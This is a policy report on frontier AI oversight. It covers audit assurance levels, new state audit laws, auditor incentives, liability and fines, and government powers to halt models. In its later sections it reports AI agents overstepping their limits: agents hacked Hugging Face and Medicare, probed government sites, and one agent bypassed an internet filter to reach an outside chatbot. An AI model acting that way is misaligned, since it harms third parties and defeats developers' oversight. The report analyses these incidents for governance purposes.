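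| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, Alder's auditor would read the outside team's contract and ask staff whether the four weeks had passed, largely taking their word for it. At AAL-2, the auditor would check the logs, repeat some of the break-in tests, and confirm that the model Alder tested was the one it released. At AAL-3, the auditor would have watched Alder make the decision.

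AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company, or a government behind it, is trying to cheat. The paper suggests that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

The levels measure the auditor's confidence, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence in an AAL-3 audit that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company with a good report may also have had problems when the audit began, because auditors usually let a company fix what they find before they publish. That helps safety, but the public learns less about how the company behaves when no auditor is there.

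In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets during audits. It gave early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 as possible but uncertain dates.

Practice was well behind. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They usually made a single assessment under a confidential contract, and few looked at how a company made its decisions. One of the first assessments that the paper counts as an AAL-1 audit was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

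### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois has the most detailed rules for these audits. SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July, making Illinois the first state to require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety planning and disclosure. Those rules require the company to follow its own framework, so the auditor would check promises like Alder's. The auditor must also assess the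 company's internal controls and explain any material deviation from the rules.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits make sense for material that could help an attacker, but an auditor without notes may later find it hard to defend its opinion. The Act doesn't say whether "materials" include the model itself. If the auditor can only read documents, it might provide little more than AAL-1 assurance, but it might reach AAL-2 if it can run its own tests.

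Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, so the state may not see the passage it most needs. The Act doesn't require an auditor that finds something dangerous to warn officials directly. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations, but there is no penalty for an auditor that does poor work.

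On 9 September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for auditors. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". It must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also create procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance over misrepresentations in an audit report.

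The companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to MLex (2026). An earlier version would also have let the public report misconduct by auditors (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025).

Under SB 813, California approves auditors but expressly does not require any developer to hire one. Illinois requires audits without licensing the auditors. The two approaches could complement each other if Illinois developers chose auditors that California had approved, but neither state requires this.

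In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who works alongside staff can see decisions as they happen and may notice a problem that staff would not have written down.

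Evaluators can work inside a company without being independent of it. The Boeing employees who acted for the Federal Aviation Administration had inside knowledge too, but Boeing controlled their careers. The value of embedded evaluators will therefore depend on who can dismiss them and whether they can report concerns to a regulator without the company's consent.

| | The Accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Embedded evaluators |
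|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Signatories, voluntarily | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | No developer | Anthropic and OpenAI, under their own pledges |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | No law settles this |
| Who pays | No stated rule | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result | No law settles this |
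| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | Nobody, though the Act requires expertise | The Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| Who reads the findings | A committee of the company's board | The company in full; the state and public with redactions | SB 813 has no rule on publishing findings | No law settles this |

### What happens when the client pays

Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on an auditor's findings. This stops developers from paying more for a favourable report, but auditors still want their contracts renewed. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and expects a satisfied client to stay for five more years. A harsh report could cost it $5 million in future fees, even though its annual fee doesn't depend on what it finds. Over time, lenient auditors keep more clients than strict ones, even if no developer asks for a favourable report.

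An auditor also has a reputation to protect. If it approves everyone, customers and insurers will stop trusting its reports, and developers will have less reason to buy them. But this pressure works only if false approvals are discovered. An auditor could approve weak safeguards against a rare catastrophe for years before anything happened to expose the mistake.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a solution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with high potential to pollute had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers report the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the state's pollution regulator, they took 473 plants and randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for two years, while the other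 240 continued as before. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a method known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a pollution standard.

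The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives changed the reports, and that the new system didn't just attract more honest people.

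The trial is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors without further checks, but it tested the changes as a package, so it can't show whether, for instance, random assignment would work without central payment. The engineers could also check an auditor's reading against their own by putting an instrument in the chimney. A back-check of an AI audit could establish whether a company had run a test or released the same model it tested. It could not establish as clearly whether the company's safeguards were adequate, because no instrument measures adequacy.

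None of the AI schemes requires random assignment, central payment or back-checks. Illinois comes closest on financial independence, since it bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest. SB 813 has similar safeguards and adds the threat of losing state approval, but it doesn't require the state to repeat any of an auditor's work. The Accord's text contains none of these protections.

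Brundage and colleagues propose stronger protections for auditor independence at their highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay, and an oversight body can read the unredacted report and inspect the audit. AAL-4 uses several independently selected teams. At AAL-2, the paper relies on weaker measures, such as waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and limits on an auditor's dependence on one client. The paper also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the financial auditors of American public companies.

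AAL-3 is difficult mainly because of the monitoring and access it requires. Changing who pays the auditors is much easier. SB 315 already makes large developers share the cost of running the Act, so the legislature could collect audit fees the same way and let the state assign auditors from an approved list. Developers could reasonably object if the state chose an auditor that also worked for a competitor or didn't understand their systems, so the state could let them reject a candidate for a stated reason without letting them choose the most lenient one.

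### Approval in exchange for legal protection

Some proposals would give private overseers a larger role. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that joined would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for compensation) when customers misuse their models to harm someone.

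Ball argues that a single government regulator would probably adapt too slowly to frontier AI. Several private bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and compete on cost. Like *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he later co-wrote, his proposal calls for examining the whole company, because models change too often to be a stable basis for regulation.

Private bodies could compete for clients by requiring less of them, leading to a race to the bottom. To prevent this, Ball proposes that the government license these bodies, review their work, and withdraw the licence of any that ignores developers' violations. A body that competed by being lenient would then risk losing its whole business.

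The first version of SB 813 contained a similar bargain. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that California's Attorney General would have approved private bodies for three years at a time and set minimum requirements for their plans and conflict-of-interest rules. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators later removed this presumption. Under the signed law, a court may consider an audit that followed an identified standard, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

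Ball's proposal would still let developers choose who judges them. That choice distorted the audits in Gujarat, and a favourable judgement would be worth more to developers under the proposal because it would protect them from lawsuits. Government supervision might prevent similar distortion, but officials would need enough expertise to recognise a lenient oversight body. They might also hesitate to close one that oversaw several of the largest developers.

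Victims could lose out too. If a criminal used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim could still sue the criminal, who might be impossible to find or have no money. A developer that had met the higher standard would owe nothing for the misuse, even if it could have prevented the theft at little cost. Ball replies that the public would gain from safer practices across the industry. That may be a good exchange if certification prevents a lot of harm, but the people who bear the remaining losses would have no say. A compensation fund paid for by certified developers would make the exchange fairer.

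The protection covers only misuse by customers, so OpenAI could not have relied on it for the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins, which its own agents carried out. Because joining is optional, the bargain attracts only developers that fear lawsuits enough to accept closer oversight.

### Whether there are enough auditors

There are probably enough qualified people for a few limited audits, but not for deep audits of every leading developer. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that auditing, in the full sense they give the term, did not yet exist. An AAL-2 audit needs specialists in fields such as computer security, biology and corporate governance, and one organisation may have to hire others to cover them all. Large accounting firms know how to examine internal controls, but to work in Illinois they would also need experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety.

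The deadlines leave little time to train more people, especially under the Accord. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the Illinois law gave the field roughly a year and a half to prepare for mandatory audits. California's criteria for approving auditors are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois requirement begins, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has approved any.

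The market may also be too small to support independent auditors. If each of the Accord's six signatories bought a $1 million audit every year, they would spend $6 million in total. A firm with three of them as its only clients would get a third of its income from each, so it would have a strong reason not to offend any of them. Auditors could reduce this dependence by working for smaller AI companies or other industries, but they would then have less time for frontier models. For comparison, California officials estimated that running the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, although the bill would have covered auditors of many kinds of AI.

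Legally required audits should attract more auditors, because they give firms a reason to hire and train people. Waiting for a complete profession to appear first could take a long time. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". But the first mandatory audits will probably be closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-3. Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, which will help readers judge how thorough an audit was, but it doesn't require them to state a level of assurance.

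## Penalties, lawsuits and what they deter

An auditor can find that a developer broke its own safety rules, but only a regulator or a court can make the developer pay fines or damages. In the United States, they would mostly have to rely on laws older than frontier AI, an approach the Trump administration prefers. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On 9 October 2026, the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but specified no penalty for failing to do so.

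Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws may be too weak to deal with AI agents that act on their own. Few precedents establish who pays for damage these agents cause or how careful a developer has to be.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show three things:

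1. The company said something, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers interpreted the company's words reasonably.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Suppose a company that signed the White House Accord has no external auditor by the deadline of 31 December 2026, but in January it tells customers on its website that independent experts check its safety controls. The FTC would have a strong case because the statement is false, a hospital choosing a model could reasonably believe it, and it might well affect the hospital's choice.

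The FTC's case is much weaker if the company misses the deadline and says nothing. The agency would have to argue that signing the Accord was a claim to consumers, most of whom have never read it. Breaking a promise is also not deceptive if the company sincerely intended to keep it. And some promises are hard to break, such as the one to "aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January.

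Section 5 therefore gives voluntary commitments some legal force, mainly against companies that make specific claims and conceal that they are untrue. A company faces less legal risk if it promises little or openly changes a promise in advance, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The FTC can also bring an unfairness case, which does not depend on a promise, but it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

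For a first violation of Section 5, the FTC usually obtains an order that sets rules for the company's conduct, and it can seek a fine if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Members of the public cannot sue under Section 5.

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed the investigation on 30 September. A senior official told ABC News that it concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency then demanded OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents about security incidents and safeguards, and some of their marketing materials. Investigators can use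 these to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

### Carelessness and defective products

People who are harmed can sue under tort law, which in the United States comes mostly from state courts. Its broadest rule is negligence, which requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage.

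Two years before the attack on Hugging Face, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagined a case much like it in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. In their example, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions.

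The table applies the four elements to Hugging Face and to the hospital patient who received the wrong drug because an AI summary left out an allergy.

| What the claimant must show | The patient against the model's developer | Hugging Face against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer could foresee that hospitals would use its model to summarise notes | OpenAI could foresee that a hacking test might endanger outsiders |
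| Breach | The developer knew, or should have known, that its model left out vital details, and did too little about it | OpenAI isolated or monitored its agents badly, or reacted too slowly to warning signs |
| Causation | The model's fault led to the injury, even though the doctor could have checked the notes | Reasonable precautions would have prevented the attack |
| Damage | Physical injury | Mainly the cost of investigation and repairs |

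Hugging Face would find causation easier to prove than the patient would, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out the attack. It could have more trouble with damage, since courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. The patient's injury clearly counts as damage, but the developer would probably blame the software firm's instructions, the hospital's procedures or the doctor.

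A company cannot escape liability by blaming its model. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, said at a congressional panel, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, *Panel*, 2026). Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that American law generally treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own bad advice.

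Victims may also be able to sue under product liability law, which covers defective designs, manufacturing faults and inadequate warnings. In some states, they can win without proving that the company was careless. But van der Merwe et al. (2024) found that the few courts to consider the question had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical product.

This may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the design was defective.

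In another case, *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman sued the developer of a chatbot that allegedly turned photographs of her into sexual images at users' request. She did not sue the users. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists claims for all three kinds of product defect, along with negligence. The developer may have less protection than a social media company would. According to Schonander and MacCarthy's *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026), Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts, is generally thought not to cover text or images that a company's own model helps to produce.

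Lawsuits over escaped agents are newer. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. In its defence, OpenAI cites its published technical report and its decisions to slow development and hold back a model. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly over claims that ChatGPT is safe. Engadget reports that eight other state attorneys general have filed a consumer-protection case.

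These cases can make developers explain themselves even if the claimants lose. Unlike METR, a court can order a company to produce internal messages and make its staff testify. But a settlement may keep that evidence private, and leaves other courts without a ruling to follow.

### Does following the rules protect a developer?

A developer that follows every applicable regulation can still lose a negligence case. Van der Merwe and his co-authors explain that American courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient, unless a legislature has decided otherwise. Two Supreme Court cases show how much depends on the wording of the law and on what the regulator approved.

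*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst inside a patient's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had examined the catheter's safety in detail before approving it, and Medtronic could not change the design without the agency's permission. Congress had also barred states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices. The Supreme Court ruled that the patient could not sue for negligence or product liability under state law, because those claims would impose such requirements. When federal law overrides state law in this way, it is called preemption.

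*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) had the opposite result. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not forbid the method. The court let her claim stand because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA, and Congress had not barred such lawsuits over drugs. Wyeth remained responsible for its label despite the FDA's approval.

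Frontier developers are closer to Wyeth's position, because they can add safeguards at any time and no American regulator approves their models before release. If Congress created a licensing system, it would have to decide whether a licence also blocked lawsuits. A law that gave developers *Riegel*'s protection without anything like the FDA's review would leave victims worse off than they are now.

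In an earlier case, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that the FDA had allowed onto the market because it was similar to an older one, without fully reviewing its safety. The ruling suggests that a quick comparison should not earn the same protection from lawsuits as a full safety review. AI developers use similar reasoning when they state in a system card that a new model is no riskier than its predecessor.

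A published safety plan can also help the plaintiff by showing that the developer knew about a danger, which makes the harm foreseeable, and that a precaution was practical. If Alder, the imaginary developer that promised four weeks of outside testing, released a model after one week, a victim's lawyer would show the jury that promise. The jury could take it into account but would not have to treat it as the legal standard of care, since a company may promise more than reasonable care requires.

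The lawyer could also use Alder's plan against Birch. Birch promised only "safeguards proportionate to the risk", which probably satisfies SB 53. But courts treat a failure to follow industry safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. If Alder and most other developers tested for four weeks, Birch would have to explain why one week was enough. Vague promises make it easier to comply with SB 53, but they may not protect a developer from a negligence claim.

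Birch might still be liable even if every developer tested for only a week, because a court can find an entire industry careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm. The boats lacked working radio receivers, which could have picked up weather warnings. Most other tugs lacked them too, but the court found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo.

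Some lawmakers want to give compliant developers more protection. An Illinois proposal, SB 3444, would shield a developer from liability for certain very large harms if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. These harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore avoid liability for a disaster by publishing the reports, while remaining liable for smaller accidents.

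### Europe's new product rules

The European Union is making it easier for injured people to sue over software. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

If the hospital patient sued in the EU, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court would presume that the product was defective if the developer refused, or if the product had broken a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court could also presume a defect or causal link that the patient had shown to be likely. The developer could not use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

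It is less clear whether breaking the AI Act's duties on systemic risk would trigger the presumption of a defect, because a court would have to decide whether those duties were meant to prevent the injury in question.

Here too, complying with the law protects a company only if it can show that a legal requirement caused the defect. The company can also argue that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. This argument could help AI developers, who often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does, but it would be weaker if other researchers had already described the problem.

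Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so Hugging Face could not use it. It mainly covers death, injury, damage to private property and lost personal data. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault, but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. Companies and others the product rules do not cover still depend on national laws.

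### What a fine has to exceed

As Coglianese and Lazer's model implies, a fine deters a company that considers only money if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *F* is the fine, *p* is the chance of having to pay it, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. For a large developer, the maximum *F* is $1 million per violation under SB 53 and 3% of worldwide annual turnover under the AI Act.

Sherwood News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annual recurring revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. This figure projects recent sales over a full year. The EU bases its fines on actual turnover, which is usually lower in a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's turnover were $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million.

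Suppose a company of this size plans to release a model that will raise its revenue by 5%, or $1 billion a year. Its framework requires four weeks of outside testing first. Skipping the test would bring in about $77 million in extra revenue ($1 billion × 4/52).

| Chance of paying the maximum fine | Expected fine for one violation of SB 53 | Expected fine under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
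| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $600 million |

SB 53's fine would not deter this company even if the company were certain to pay it. California would have to prove 77 separate violations to cancel out the gain, and it is unclear how a court would count them. At this run rate, the company earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine would deter the company if its chance of paying were above roughly 13%.

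These figures somewhat overstate the temptation, because revenue is not profit and a delayed release may postpone some sales without losing them. But regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of it, the fine would be $60 million, and a company certain to be fined would still gain more than it paid. The Commission has not announced any fine under these rules, so companies have no record from which to estimate how large a fine would be or how likely.

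A penalty set as a percentage of revenue also rises as the company grows. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million, the level at which SB 53's heavier duties begin, but only 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The California legislature could replace the fixed sum with a share of revenue without changing any safety rule.

A company that breaks SB 53 also risks bad publicity, an investigation and the loss of cautious customers. Its breach could support a case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. This is less than SB 53's own fine, but misleading statements to many customers can produce many violations. SB 53 may therefore deter companies more by creating evidence for other cases than through its fine.

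### Where lawsuits fail

Damages can be much larger than fines, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets faces a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $500 million because it would go bankrupt before compensating everyone. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger would prevent five times its cost in expected harm, yet the developer would save money by refusing it. This problem is worst for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

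Stricter liability would make it easier for victims to win, but they would still be competing for the same developer's assets. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a bill that would make frontier developers pay for any catastrophic harm their models cause, without victims having to prove a defect. Compulsory insurance could increase the money available, and an insurer might demand better safeguards before offering cover.

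The panel that Keith describes discussed an insurance scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs accidents at American nuclear plants. The act caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues say this helps victims receive compensation quickly, but the cap does not limit the harm itself, and the public would still bear any costs above it.

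Many victims will never know whom to sue. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may not learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was. If only one victim in twenty can trace a loss to the developer, the developer pays for about a twentieth of the harm, even if every claim succeeds. Some damage, such as interference with an election, may not give any individual grounds to sue.

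Victims without a contract face further difficulties. The patient had no contract with the model's developer, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the attack. Such victims can sue for negligence, but they cannot rely on promises or warranties the developer gave its customers. They must prove that the developer was careless, and they often get no compensation for financial losses.

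Contracts can also move the cost away from the developer. Dickinson Wright describes one major provider's new terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. These terms do not bind the patient, but they could stop a hospital that compensated her from recovering the money from the provider. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would bar enforcement of clauses that unreasonably limit liability.

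Lawsuits are also slow. A case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first. By the time a court decides whether a developer's testing in 2026 was reasonable, the testing methods may be long out of date. Van der Merwe and his co-authors conclude that tort law is a useful addition to regulation but cannot replace it.

### Two bills on hacking by agents

Existing hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents that break into computers without being told to. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access without authorisation and lets victims with at least $5,000 in losses sue, but the developer may not have intended the break-in or known about it. Two proposals in Congress would address this gap.

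Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable if they knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop violations.

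OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had no reason to know its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability when they attacked Hugging Face. A case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Published safety frameworks and other developers' practices would again be useful evidence, so the bill would bring some of negligence law into hacking law.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says both proposals would create grounds to sue operators and developers over hacking. This would matter most to a victim like Hugging Face, which had no contract for the test and might recover little in an ordinary negligence case.

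Murphy says his bill would force the heads of AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison. Panelists in Keith's account warned against assuming criminal intent merely because an agent did something unlawful. The "had reason to know" standard is also close to a test of carelessness, which is a low bar for a crime. Executives who fear prosecution may be slower to report an incident, so Congress would need to decide how the bill fits with any duty to report.

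Neither proposal had become law by 4 December 2026. The current Congress ends in January, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president.

The hospital patient would gain little from either proposal, since her case involved no hacking. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would help her more. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let individuals sue in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. She would no longer have to persuade a state court that software is a product, but she would still have to show that the model caused her injury.

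## Powers to stop a model, and checks on the government that uses them

Fines and damages mostly come after harm, and they do not keep a dangerous model out of use while a case goes on. A developer can usually stop its model quickly because it controls the computers that run it. A government can order the developer to do so, but the legal basis for such an order is often new, borrowed from another field, or still only a bill.

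### Developers that stop themselves

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it said it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).

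OpenAI ordered a broader pause in September after a smaller failure. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on the internet addresses it could look up and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

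Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI lost time in a competitive market through these pauses, so they are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop when its safeguards fail. But OpenAI chose what to stop and decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue, and no outside body had to agree to a restart. OpenAI had evidently resumed some of the work by 1 December, when AISI published tests of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

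A developer also can only pause in response to failures it has noticed. OpenAI did not pause when an agent entered Australia's Medicare portal in June, because it did not find the break-in until August.

### Eighteen days of export controls

The US government has used export law to force one company to withdraw its models. Export controls limit what companies may send or disclose to foreigners, usually for reasons of national security. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

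Public reports traced the letter to another American company. The company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic said it could not quickly tell foreign users from others, so it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The letter's focus on foreigners was a poor match for the reported danger, since an American criminal could use the same trick as a foreign spy.

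| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence; Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore access |

The first and last letters were 18 days apart, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick said the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.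 Anthropic announced the end of the controls in a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

The letter relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

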